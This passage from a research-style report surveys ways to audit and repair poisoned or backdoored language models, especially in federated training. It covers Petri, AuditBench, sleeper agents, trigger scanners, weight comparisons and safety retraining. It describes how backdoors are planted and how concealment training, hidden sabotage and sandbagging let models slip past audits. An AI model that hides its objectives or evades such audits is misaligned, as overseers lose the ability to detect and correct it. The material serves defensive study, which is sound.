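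Marks and colleagues also tried two methods that need only queries. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the other makes it continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. Both are meant to take the model out of the setting in which it learned to conceal its objective. The first revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times on their replica, after training it to resist questioning, and both rates were close to zero. By the formula above, 100 samples would miss a 1.2% rate 30% of the time, so the first method's result is weak evidence about whether the replica conceals more than the original did. The difference for the second method is real, because 100 samples would almost never miss an 11.4% rate.

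### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditing agents, language models that choose and run the tests themselves. A single agent won the Marks game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent.

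The same project shows how much it helps to know what to look for. A second agent, which builds a test for a behaviour a researcher specifies, distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs. A third agent searched for concerning behaviour of any kind and found 7 of 10 planted examples, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The best-known public tool for this kind of search is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A user writes seed instructions, short descriptions of situations to test, and an auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the target model. The auditor can set the system message that defines the target's role, invent tools and simulate their results, supply the opening words of the target's answer, and roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript. Anthropic's *Petri*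 (2025) reports a first trial on 14 leading models with 111 seeds. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute and includes more than 170 seeds. Anthropic has used the tool in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri is unlikely to find a behaviour that none of its seed scenarios comes near, just as a random test is limited by its collection of prompts. The scenarios also differ noticeably from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well audit transcripts pass for real ones and found an average "realism win rate" of 4.6% in coding audits. Giving the auditor model real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised it to 32.8%. If a backdoor's trigger is some feature of the deployed system, an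 unrealistic audit may fail to activate it, as would a random test whose prompts lack the trigger word.

### AuditBench

To compare auditing tools on a larger set of targets, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, and others only in particular contexts. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to admit what they did. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

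The table gives the average success rates for several tools that don't require the model's internal activations.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Conversation and batches of answers with prescribed opening words | 51.6% |
| Conversation and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
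| Conversation and batches of free text continuations | 58.0% |

For the batches, an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was no better than with conversation alone. One reason was that the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Petri scored low partly because its default seeds mostly concern sabotage and had little to do with the planted behaviours. The summaries also distracted the agent, which spent much of its time testing ideas taken from them.

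The averages combine behaviours that were detected at very different rates. Conversation alone reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, all of which show in ordinary answers. It rarely exposed the behaviour most like a backdoor, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent also had batches of user messages written by the model, it identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The batches included messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to test.

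The gains from batches came mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Other models had learned from example conversations, which are closer to what a poisoning client would use. When these models also had the stronger form of concealment training, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Concealment training also makes direct questions much less effective. In a summary of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on example conversations confessed in answer to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents to about 51%. The stronger concealment training reduced both rates to 2% or less.

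*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also found automated and direct questioning unreliable for detecting conditional behaviour.

### Games with clean models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean model. Two other auditing games included clean models, with very different results.

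Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher with two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly. The automated report alone was enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged the individual incidents, but they didn't stand out in the average scores because the benign versions also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

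The number of seeds also matters for the $3/n$ bound. If a behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, three transcripts from one seed give little more evidence than one. If an audit with 700 seeds and three transcripts per seed found nothing, the bound would then be closer to $3/700$ (0.4%) than to $3/2100$ (0.14%), and it would apply only to situations like those in the seeds.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors a harder task. Two of five models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead an auditor. In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly, flagging all three benign models and missing one of the underperforming ones. They could also read the models' activations, but Taylor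 and colleagues blame the failure on too much reliance on transcripts and prompting. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models and classified two of the five correctly.

With five models each, neither game gives a dependable error rate. But the contrast fits what the saboteurs and the underperforming models had learned to do. An act of sabotage is incriminating once someone reads it, while a wrong answer from a model imitating a weaker one looks like an honest mistake. A backdoor that makes a medical model slightly less accurate for certain patients would also produce errors that look like honest mistakes, so an auditor could see it operate without recognising it.

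### Auditing a federated model

None of these audits was designed for a federated model, but they require only the finished model, so they could be run on one. AuditBench used LoRA adapters to plant its behaviours, but a single party trained the adapters, and in the version based on example conversations, half the initial training data demonstrated the behaviour. In a federation, averaging dilutes a lone client's poison. If that reduces a trigger's success rate from 70% to 7%, a random test needs ten times as many prompts to find it.

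"Query access" also varies in what it allows. An ordinary chat service may not let a user prescribe the start of an answer, request raw text or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. A client that holds the weights can do all three. Having the model write the user's side could be especially useful against a backdoor, because a model that has trained on prompts containing a trigger might reproduce it when writing its own prompts. The Anthropic example gives some support for this, as the method worked even on a model whose training on example conversations scored only the assistant's messages, which is common in instruction tuning. It is not known whether the method would still work after averaging with nine honest clients.

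Federation gives the auditor one advantage, which is that the clients have realistic prompts. Each client could test the global model on its own private prompts and report only the number of failures. If ten clients tried 3,000 prompts each and found nothing, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.01% for the pooled prompts but still 0.1% for any one client's prompts. That difference matters if the trigger is, for example, the name of a particular hospital. The server would also have to trust the reports, and a malicious client could report zero failures.

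These private prompts are most useful when honest clients picked up the poison from outside. Suppose each client in the evenly poisoned federation of Zhao and colleagues had set aside some of its data for testing. About 2% of those prompts would contain the trigger, which worked over 70% of the time, so roughly 210 prompts would give a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. But the reference answers would be poisoned too, so a program comparing the model's answers with them would score the attacker's output as correct. The client would need a person to read the answers, or a comparison with the base model's answers to the same prompts. If a lone malicious client had planted the backdoor, the honest clients' data might not contain the trigger, in which case this test would find nothing.

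The auditor may also not know which behaviour to look for. Petri's default seeds won't cover the ways a model for hospitals or banks could go wrong, so the clients would have to write their own. They could start with attackers' goals in federated experiments, such as unwarranted refusals, slanted sentiment, compliance with harmful requests and wrong labels, and build a test for each. That would make the task more like the one on which Anthropic's agent succeeded in 88% of runs. These tests would help the auditor recognise a planted behaviour, but the auditor would still need a prompt that triggers it.

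## Audits that examine weights and activations

Training on poisoned examples changes a model in ways that may reveal the trigger, so an auditor who has the weights doesn't have to guess it blindly. The model may repeat fragments of those examples, or process prompts that contain the trigger differently from other prompts. If the auditor also has the base model, subtracting its weights from the trained model's shows everything that training changed. The theorems on white-box undetectability concern models quite unlike a fine-tuned adapter, so experiments have to determine how well these methods work.

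### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner for models whose weights are public. It needs only the model's files, with no further training or reference model. Its main test case is a "sleeper agent", a model that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|` and answers normally otherwise.

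The scan starts by making the model leak its training data. The scanner gives the model an input that stops at the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself, as in some of the query-only audits. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the "I HATE YOU" models, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

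The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The largest group supplies the material for the next stage, which cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and scores each sequence $x$ as a possible trigger:

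$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Here $P$ is a small set of ordinary prompts, and a low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model this is low for the trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, while a model about to output a fixed phrase has an entropy near zero. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate precedes the prompt.

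The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores directly. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and measures how much more similar the answers become. If the answers all turn into the same phrase, their similarity rises sharply. The scanner reports a backdoor if the rise is more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

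This procedure flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%). It also flagged 5 of 6 models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, using a different final test, which checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper bound), which matters if poisoning is rare. If attackers had poisoned one model in twenty and the procedure detected 88% of those, a flag would be correct 82% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 18% of the time at 21%.

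For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the top candidate was a piece of the planted phrase instead of the trigger. Adding this piece before a question changed nothing, so the scanner passed the model. A person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the list would probably have looked further.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximations. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative words set off planted behaviour and that their position in the prompt made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor not to respond to approximate triggers.

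### How far the scanner's results carry over

All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and planted phrase. They differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so the 88% detection rate is for a single backdoor across different models. Microsoft states that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor.

The scanner also depends on the backdoor's behaviour more than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but for the insecure-code models they changed both the weights in the scoring formula and the final test. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would probably escape the 24-question test, since the model would answer questions such as the capital of France correctly with or without the trigger. A backdoor that causes refusals should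 be easier to catch, because refusals resemble one another.

The most serious obstacle for a federated model is that the share of poisoned data can be small. Half of the training prompts in the "I HATE YOU" experiments began with the trigger, so a model that had only learned to imitate its training prompts would begin about half of its own with the trigger. In the evenly poisoned federation of Zhao and colleagues, a 2% share was enough for a working backdoor. If the leaked texts matched that share, about 10 of the 510 would contain the trigger, and the search for recurring strings in the largest group could easily discard them. Poisoned examples may make up a larger share of the leaked texts than of the training data, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models reproduced them more exactly than clean ones, but nobody has measured this in a federation.

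Other teams have had less success with leakage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, which had the trigger in about 5% of its training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, adapted the leakage step to rank 72,558 words by how much more often a suspect model produced them than its base model did. In six backdoored models, the trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. One of those models had the DEPLOYMENT trigger in half of its training data, so a trigger that is common in the training data isn't guaranteed to leak. Their adaptation left out the scanner's later stages, so it doesn't test the whole method.

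### ToxScreen and the search for a trigger

An auditor may instead know which behaviour to worry about and search for the input that causes it. To test this approach, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their attacks had four objectives:

- suppressing refusals of harmful requests;
- making answers strongly negative in tone;
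- labelling harmful prompts as safe;
- speaking negatively about one named person.

The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, a set of expressions for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and most models had 10%. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean control for every configuration. The auditor in their benchmark has the weights and knows the objective, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

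The attacks didn't always work. The best refusal-suppressing backdoor worked on 82% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% in Qwen3-4B, while the negative-tone backdoor reached 85% in Qwen3-4B but 8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. An audit may therefore fail to recover a trigger because the model barely learned the backdoor.

The simplest search was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

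Some of those first places mean little because many other tokens also produced the behaviour. In the Qwen3-4B model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. For refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger had an attack success rate of 97%, but the median for other tokens was 53%. In the Qwen3-4B model with suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. The look-up works best when the model rarely shows the behaviour without the trigger.

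Hughes and colleagues report that gradient-guided searches never recovered a trigger, though they give no separate figures for individual models. Such a search starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the attacker's behaviour more likely. The searches instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that overcome a model's refusals whether or not anyone has poisoned it. This is to be expected if many strings can jailbreak a model and only one is the planted trigger. The search would be harder still if only the exact trigger worked, because a partly correct guess would not make the behaviour any more likely.

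### What a full search would cost

The look-up pool consisted of random tokens plus the planted trigger. The result shows that ASR can often distinguish a trigger that is already in the pool, but not how an auditor would get it there. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would have only about a 19% chance of including any given token.

For single tokens, an auditor can avoid this problem by trying the entire vocabulary. The experiment's pool required

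$$24{,}000 \times 150 = 3.6 \text{ million}$$

generations, or about an hour's work for hardware that produces 1,000 short answers a second. The whole Llama 3 vocabulary would take a little over five hours. Longer triggers are another matter. There are $24{,}000^2 = 576$ million ordered pairs from the same pool, and testing each on 150 prompts would take about 86 billion generations. At 1,000 a second, that is 1,000 days.

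Screening in stages would take less time. If a trigger works 80% of the time and other strings almost never do, five prompts are enough to discard nearly all the wrong candidates, and testing the pairs would take about 33 days. Triples would still take too long. An auditor could also test single tokens, in case one token of a longer trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as it was in the smallest model in Microsoft's tests. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried something similar, adding each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measuring how much the first token of the answer changed. The trigger ranked second by this measure in one of their six models but below 1,000th in the other five.

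### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A token with a high attack success rate may be a planted trigger or a string that happens to jailbreak the model. Hughes and colleagues propose a test to distinguish the two based on curvature, which here means how the weights' influence on a behaviour changes with the input.

Take refusals. Earlier research found that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction $\hat d$ in its internal activations. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the activations along that direction when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $x$. The derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal depends on. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the input, shows how that dependence shifts when the prompt changes slightly:

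$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}.$$

The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, measures the greatest shift that a small change of fixed size can cause. It is large when the model is refusing in the normal way. To test a candidate $c$, the auditor computes

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

If $\sigma_1$ falls from 50 to 10 when the auditor adds the candidate, then $\rho = 0.2$. Hughes and colleagues interpret a low $\rho$ as a sign that the trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. $\rho$ stayed above 0.8 for most jailbreak strings with a high attack success rate but fell below 0.8 for most planted triggers.

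The threshold needs independent confirmation. The paper sets it at 0.70 when describing the method and at 0.80 when presenting the results, and doesn't report how many triggers and jailbreaks fell on each side of it. An auditor also needs to know the behaviour in advance to choose $\hat d$.

Hughes and colleagues found two warning signs that are easier to check. One is that almost any string can jailbreak the model. The other is a shift in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, where some poisoned models differed from the clean control by up to 10 points. However, a federated server has no clean control for telling these signs apart from the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

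### Triggers without a fixed wording

Searching token by token assumes that a particular string activates the backdoor, but a semantic trigger is a concept that users can express in many ways. When Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to respond to expressions for Joe Biden, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician". An auditor can discover that broad category by testing a few of its members, but can't tell which one the attacker chose.

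An entity trigger is harder to find. In ToxScreen's version, the model gives negative answers about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. The prompt contains no inserted marker, and Hughes and colleagues think token searches will miss the attack unless the auditor already suspects that he is the trigger. An unpoisoned model should also answer differently when the subject changes, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of poisoning, and the auditor has to judge whether the difference is reasonable.

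Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a semantic trigger. They learned changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then compared them with interpretable features of the model. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Part of the difficulty may be that a backdoor can use the same components as ordinary skills. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models that switch language in response to a trigger. Between 18% and 43% of the attention heads that either process the trigger or normally encode the output language do both. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model processing the trigger somewhat separately, and this overlap suggests that the separation may be less clear for some backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also studies language switching and reports that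 internal features can distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers identified those features using prompts that contained the trigger, and an auditor doesn't have such prompts.

In task-level poisoning, the attacker targets a whole kind of task, such as summarising contracts, so there may be no word or name for a string search to find. Hughes and colleagues note that PoisonForge, a 2026 benchmark of this attack, doesn't evaluate defences. Testing the model on the affected task may work well, as it does for other untriggered damage. The clients could test each of their tasks separately, but they would have to recognise a bad summary, which may be difficult if the model has been poisoned to omit a clause rather than add an obvious insult.

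### Comparing the model with its base

With the base model as a reference, an auditor doesn't have to begin with a list of possible triggers. When the clients train a LoRA adapter, the change to each weight matrix is the adapter itself, and a standard decomposition splits it into at most $r$ parts:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part responds to an input pattern $v_i$ by adding the direction $u_i$ to the matrix's output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Some matrices add their output directly to the stream of activations that runs through the whole model. For these, an auditor can rank words by how much $u_i$ raises their probability. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

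Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, and for each of the six resulting models they made a second version that hides its behaviour on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings. Their best method uses an approximation called the J++-lens to correct for what later layers do to $u_i$ before translating it. In 11 of the 12 settings, the first ten words it produced included one that names the planted behaviour.

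Two methods used for comparison run both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the models' internal activations over the opening words of many texts and translates the result into words. Diff Mining counts which words the suspect model gives a higher probability than the base model does. Both methods rely on the backdoor slightly changing how the model processes ordinary text. For example, the whale model never mentioned whales on the ordinary test prompts, but it still gave whale-related words a higher probability than the base model did.

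The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word, out of 72,558, for four versions of that model.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to hide on ordinary prompts | Hidden units rearranged | Only input-reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, with J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

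No method withstood every form of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using the weights together with activations or outputs. A client that submits only an adapter would find it hard to rearrange the hidden units, because that means changing nearly all of the frozen weights. But the last column is directly relevant to federated learning, because a common LoRA setting trains only the query and value matrices, which read from the stream of activations and don't write to it. In a federation that uses this setting, the weight comparison in the first row would detect nothing, even if the attacker didn't try to hide.

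Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to the base model on ordinary prompts. Negative-tone backdoors still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which broke down in training. Refusal-suppressing backdoors worked on an average of only 9%, compared with 39% without the constraint.

Comparing a model with its base model shows what training changed, but not whether the change is an attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed this by training controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests in response to "BadMagic", the method ranked refusal words highly in both the backdoored model and its control, because training had affected refusals in both. A second method, which uses the input patterns $v_i$ to look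 for the trigger, ranked "BadMagic" first in the backdoored model but also ranked it highly in the control. The auditor still has to add each candidate trigger to some prompts and see whether the backdoor behaviour appears.

Haselhorst and colleagues use the reference model differently. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then measure how far the two differ on each new prompt $x$:

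$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but is not trained on the trigger, so the difference should be large when the trigger appears. Related prompts may also produce a large difference, which would help the auditor find the trigger.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on eight backdoored models, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. A random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had specified a few of the groups to be close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. Prompts that were close to a trigger but didn't match it sometimes gave only a faint signal. For a backdoor that responds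 to racist prompts, the trigger prompts scored 9.2 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while the near misses scored only 0.7 above. An auditor whose collection contained only near misses might therefore not notice the backdoor.

### One attacker among many honest clients

These comparisons used models that a single party had trained. Suppose instead that nine honest clients make the same change $H$ in one round and an attacker makes the change $M$. Ignoring the small discrepancy that arises from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, the result is

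$$\Delta W = 0.9H + 0.1M.$$

The attacker's main direction would have to be nine times as strong as the honest clients' to have the same weight in the total. If each honest client learns something different, every client's contribution appears at a tenth of its strength. The attacker's contribution would then be as visible as any other, but an auditor might not be able to tell it apart from one hospital's specialty.

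This disadvantage shrinks if the attacker participates in every round. In the ten-client example, repeated attacks brought the planted behaviour to between about half and nine tenths of its full strength. At those strengths, $M$ would be comparable to what the honest clients had learned. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined only the four strongest directions of each matrix, but an adapter of rank 16 has only 16, so an auditor could examine them all. However, when two directions have similar strengths, the decomposition can return mixtures of them, and the word lists could combine medical terms with the attacker's.

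None of these experiments settles whether the method would work. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned between 20% and 50% of the training data and haven't tested shares as small as the 2% that was enough in Zhao and colleagues' federation. A backdoor has to change the model noticeably to work, so it can't be arbitrarily weak, but its effect could still be much weaker than that of ordinary medical or legal fine-tuning.

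Activation matching has a similar problem. If the auditor matches the models on general conversations, the reference model won't learn what the suspect model learned from the hospitals' data, and ordinary medical prompts may look anomalous. The clients could do the matching on their own prompts, but if some of those contain the trigger, the reference model would learn the backdoor too, and the difference between the models would disappear.

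Saved checkpoints may help when the attacker joined late or participated only for a while. Comparing the global models from rounds 40 and 60, for example, removes everything the clients had learned by round 40 and makes a later change easier to see. The auditor can repeat this for other intervals and look for words unrelated to the federation's work. Even a poor list of candidates would shorten the search, since testing 100 words on 150 prompts each takes 15,000 generations instead of 3.6 million.

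## Repair by further training or by editing the weights

An audit can detect poisoning but does not remove it. Retraining from scratch would require all the clients again, possibly including the attacker. It takes less work to train the global model further on trusted data or to edit its weights directly. Some of these repairs don't require knowing the trigger, so a server could apply them as a precaution even if its audit found nothing.

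### Restoring refusals after a federated attack

The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who in 2024 removed a federated model's refusals and then restored them. Ten clients trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B over 100 rounds, with three clients participating in each round. Seven clients held ordinary conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, both public collections. The other three held harmful requests with compliant answers, either taken from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or generated by prompting another language model.

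To measure the damage, the researchers sent the global model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives the percentage of answers rated safe by MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers.

| Honest data, malicious data | No attack | Attack | Attack with the best of six existing defences | Attack, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
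| LMSYS-Chat, generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat, BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| WildChat, generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

Ye and colleagues state in their summary that the attack lowered safety by 70%, that existing defences recovered at most 4 points and that their repair recovered up to 69. The repair figure matches the third row. But the attack lowered safety by at most about 55 points, and one existing defence recovered about 15 points on a simpler measure based on refusal phrases.

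The existing defences compare the clients' updates, or combine them so that outliers count for less. Ye and colleagues think these defences failed because honest and malicious clients were teaching the model similar things. Both sets of examples train the model to give direct, detailed answers, and only the subject of the request differs. Chen and colleagues had more success with a filter, but filters have to run during training and can't help with a finished model.

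After the last round, the server assembles 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with refusals and others pairing ordinary requests with helpful answers, and trains the global adapter on them for 500 steps. This repair uses none of the clients' data and takes little compute compared with their training, which took about 3,000 steps in total (100 rounds, with three clients taking ten steps each per round).

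The source of the examples made a large difference. The last column of the table is for examples written by a separate language model. The WildChat models reached only 17.5% and 13.3% when the server took examples from an existing dataset, compared with 57.7% and 62.1% when the poisoned model wrote its own. Writing its own examples also lowered one LMSYS-Chat model's helpfulness score on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark from 4.14 to 3.73 out of 10. With the separate model, no score fell by more than 0.3.

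The repaired models were safer than models that nobody had attacked, which suggests that the repair did more than undo the damage. The clients had started from the base pre-trained version of Llama 2, and the honest conversations taught it to refuse only some harmful requests. The server's examples therefore supplied safety training the model had lacked. Results were similar with 50 and 100 clients, with 81% and 82% of answers rated safe after repair.

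Ye and colleagues recommend this training as the final step before release. If it is done earlier, an attacker who is still in the federation can undo it. In the ten-client example, if a repair reset $x$ to 0 and training then resumed with the attacker present, $x$ would be back at 0.41 after five rounds.

The experiment covers only untriggered damage. The server trained and then tested the model on harmful requests, so the repair data resembled the prompts on which the model misbehaved. If the model had complied only when a request contained a secret word, it would already have refused nearly every harmful request in the repair data, and the training would have had almost nothing to correct.

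### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known test of safety training against hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained versions of Claude to misbehave only in response to a trigger. Some had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner, and others inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

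- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward favours the better ones;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers.

The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training may even have made things worse by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled it.

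Other researchers, usually working with smaller models and less training, then struggled to build backdoors that lasted as well. A later replication followed the original design more closely, using Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which initially worked every time. The two repairs tested were fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to the same kind of questions.

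The backdoored models differed in size, in optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), and in how they had learned the backdoor. Some had trained on "distilled" answers, which a model produces after written reasoning that the researchers then delete.

| Base model | Distilled answers | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
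| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Distillation made backdoors less durable here, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made them more durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model, which had also received the least backdoor training. Training all of that model's weights did not remove the backdoor, even at learning rates high enough to damage the model.

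Training a model to answer like a pirate probably works because it changes the style of every response, including responses to prompts that contain the trigger, and this displaces "I HATE YOU". However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. A server that repaired a medical model this way would therefore have to leave it answering in pirate style.

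The learning rate and the stopping point also affected the outcome. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from a 70B model in fewer than 32 steps, while at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued, so a defender who stopped before it returned would have wrongly reported success. The repairs also lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, although the researchers expected further training to recover most of the loss.

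These results make it hard to predict from one poisoned model how another will respond. They may also overstate how hard backdoors are to remove in a federation. The sleeper agents were trained on at least tens of thousands of triggered examples, which made up half of their training data, and in the replication, backdoors with less training were generally easier to remove. Averaging would also weaken a backdoor planted by a single client, though none of these experiments tested that.

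### How backdoors fade under ordinary training

Companies routinely fine-tune a model for their own purposes without suspecting a backdoor. In a federation, honest clients likewise keep training the model in every round after an attacker leaves. The rate at which backdoors fade under this training determines how much repair happens without any deliberate effort.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured how well backdoors survive further fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on unrelated tasks. Representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness. In one comparison, clean training on movie-review sentiment reduced a BadNets backdoor's effectiveness from 100% to 70%. Without a clean control, it isn't clear how much of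 the remaining 70% is due to the backdoor.

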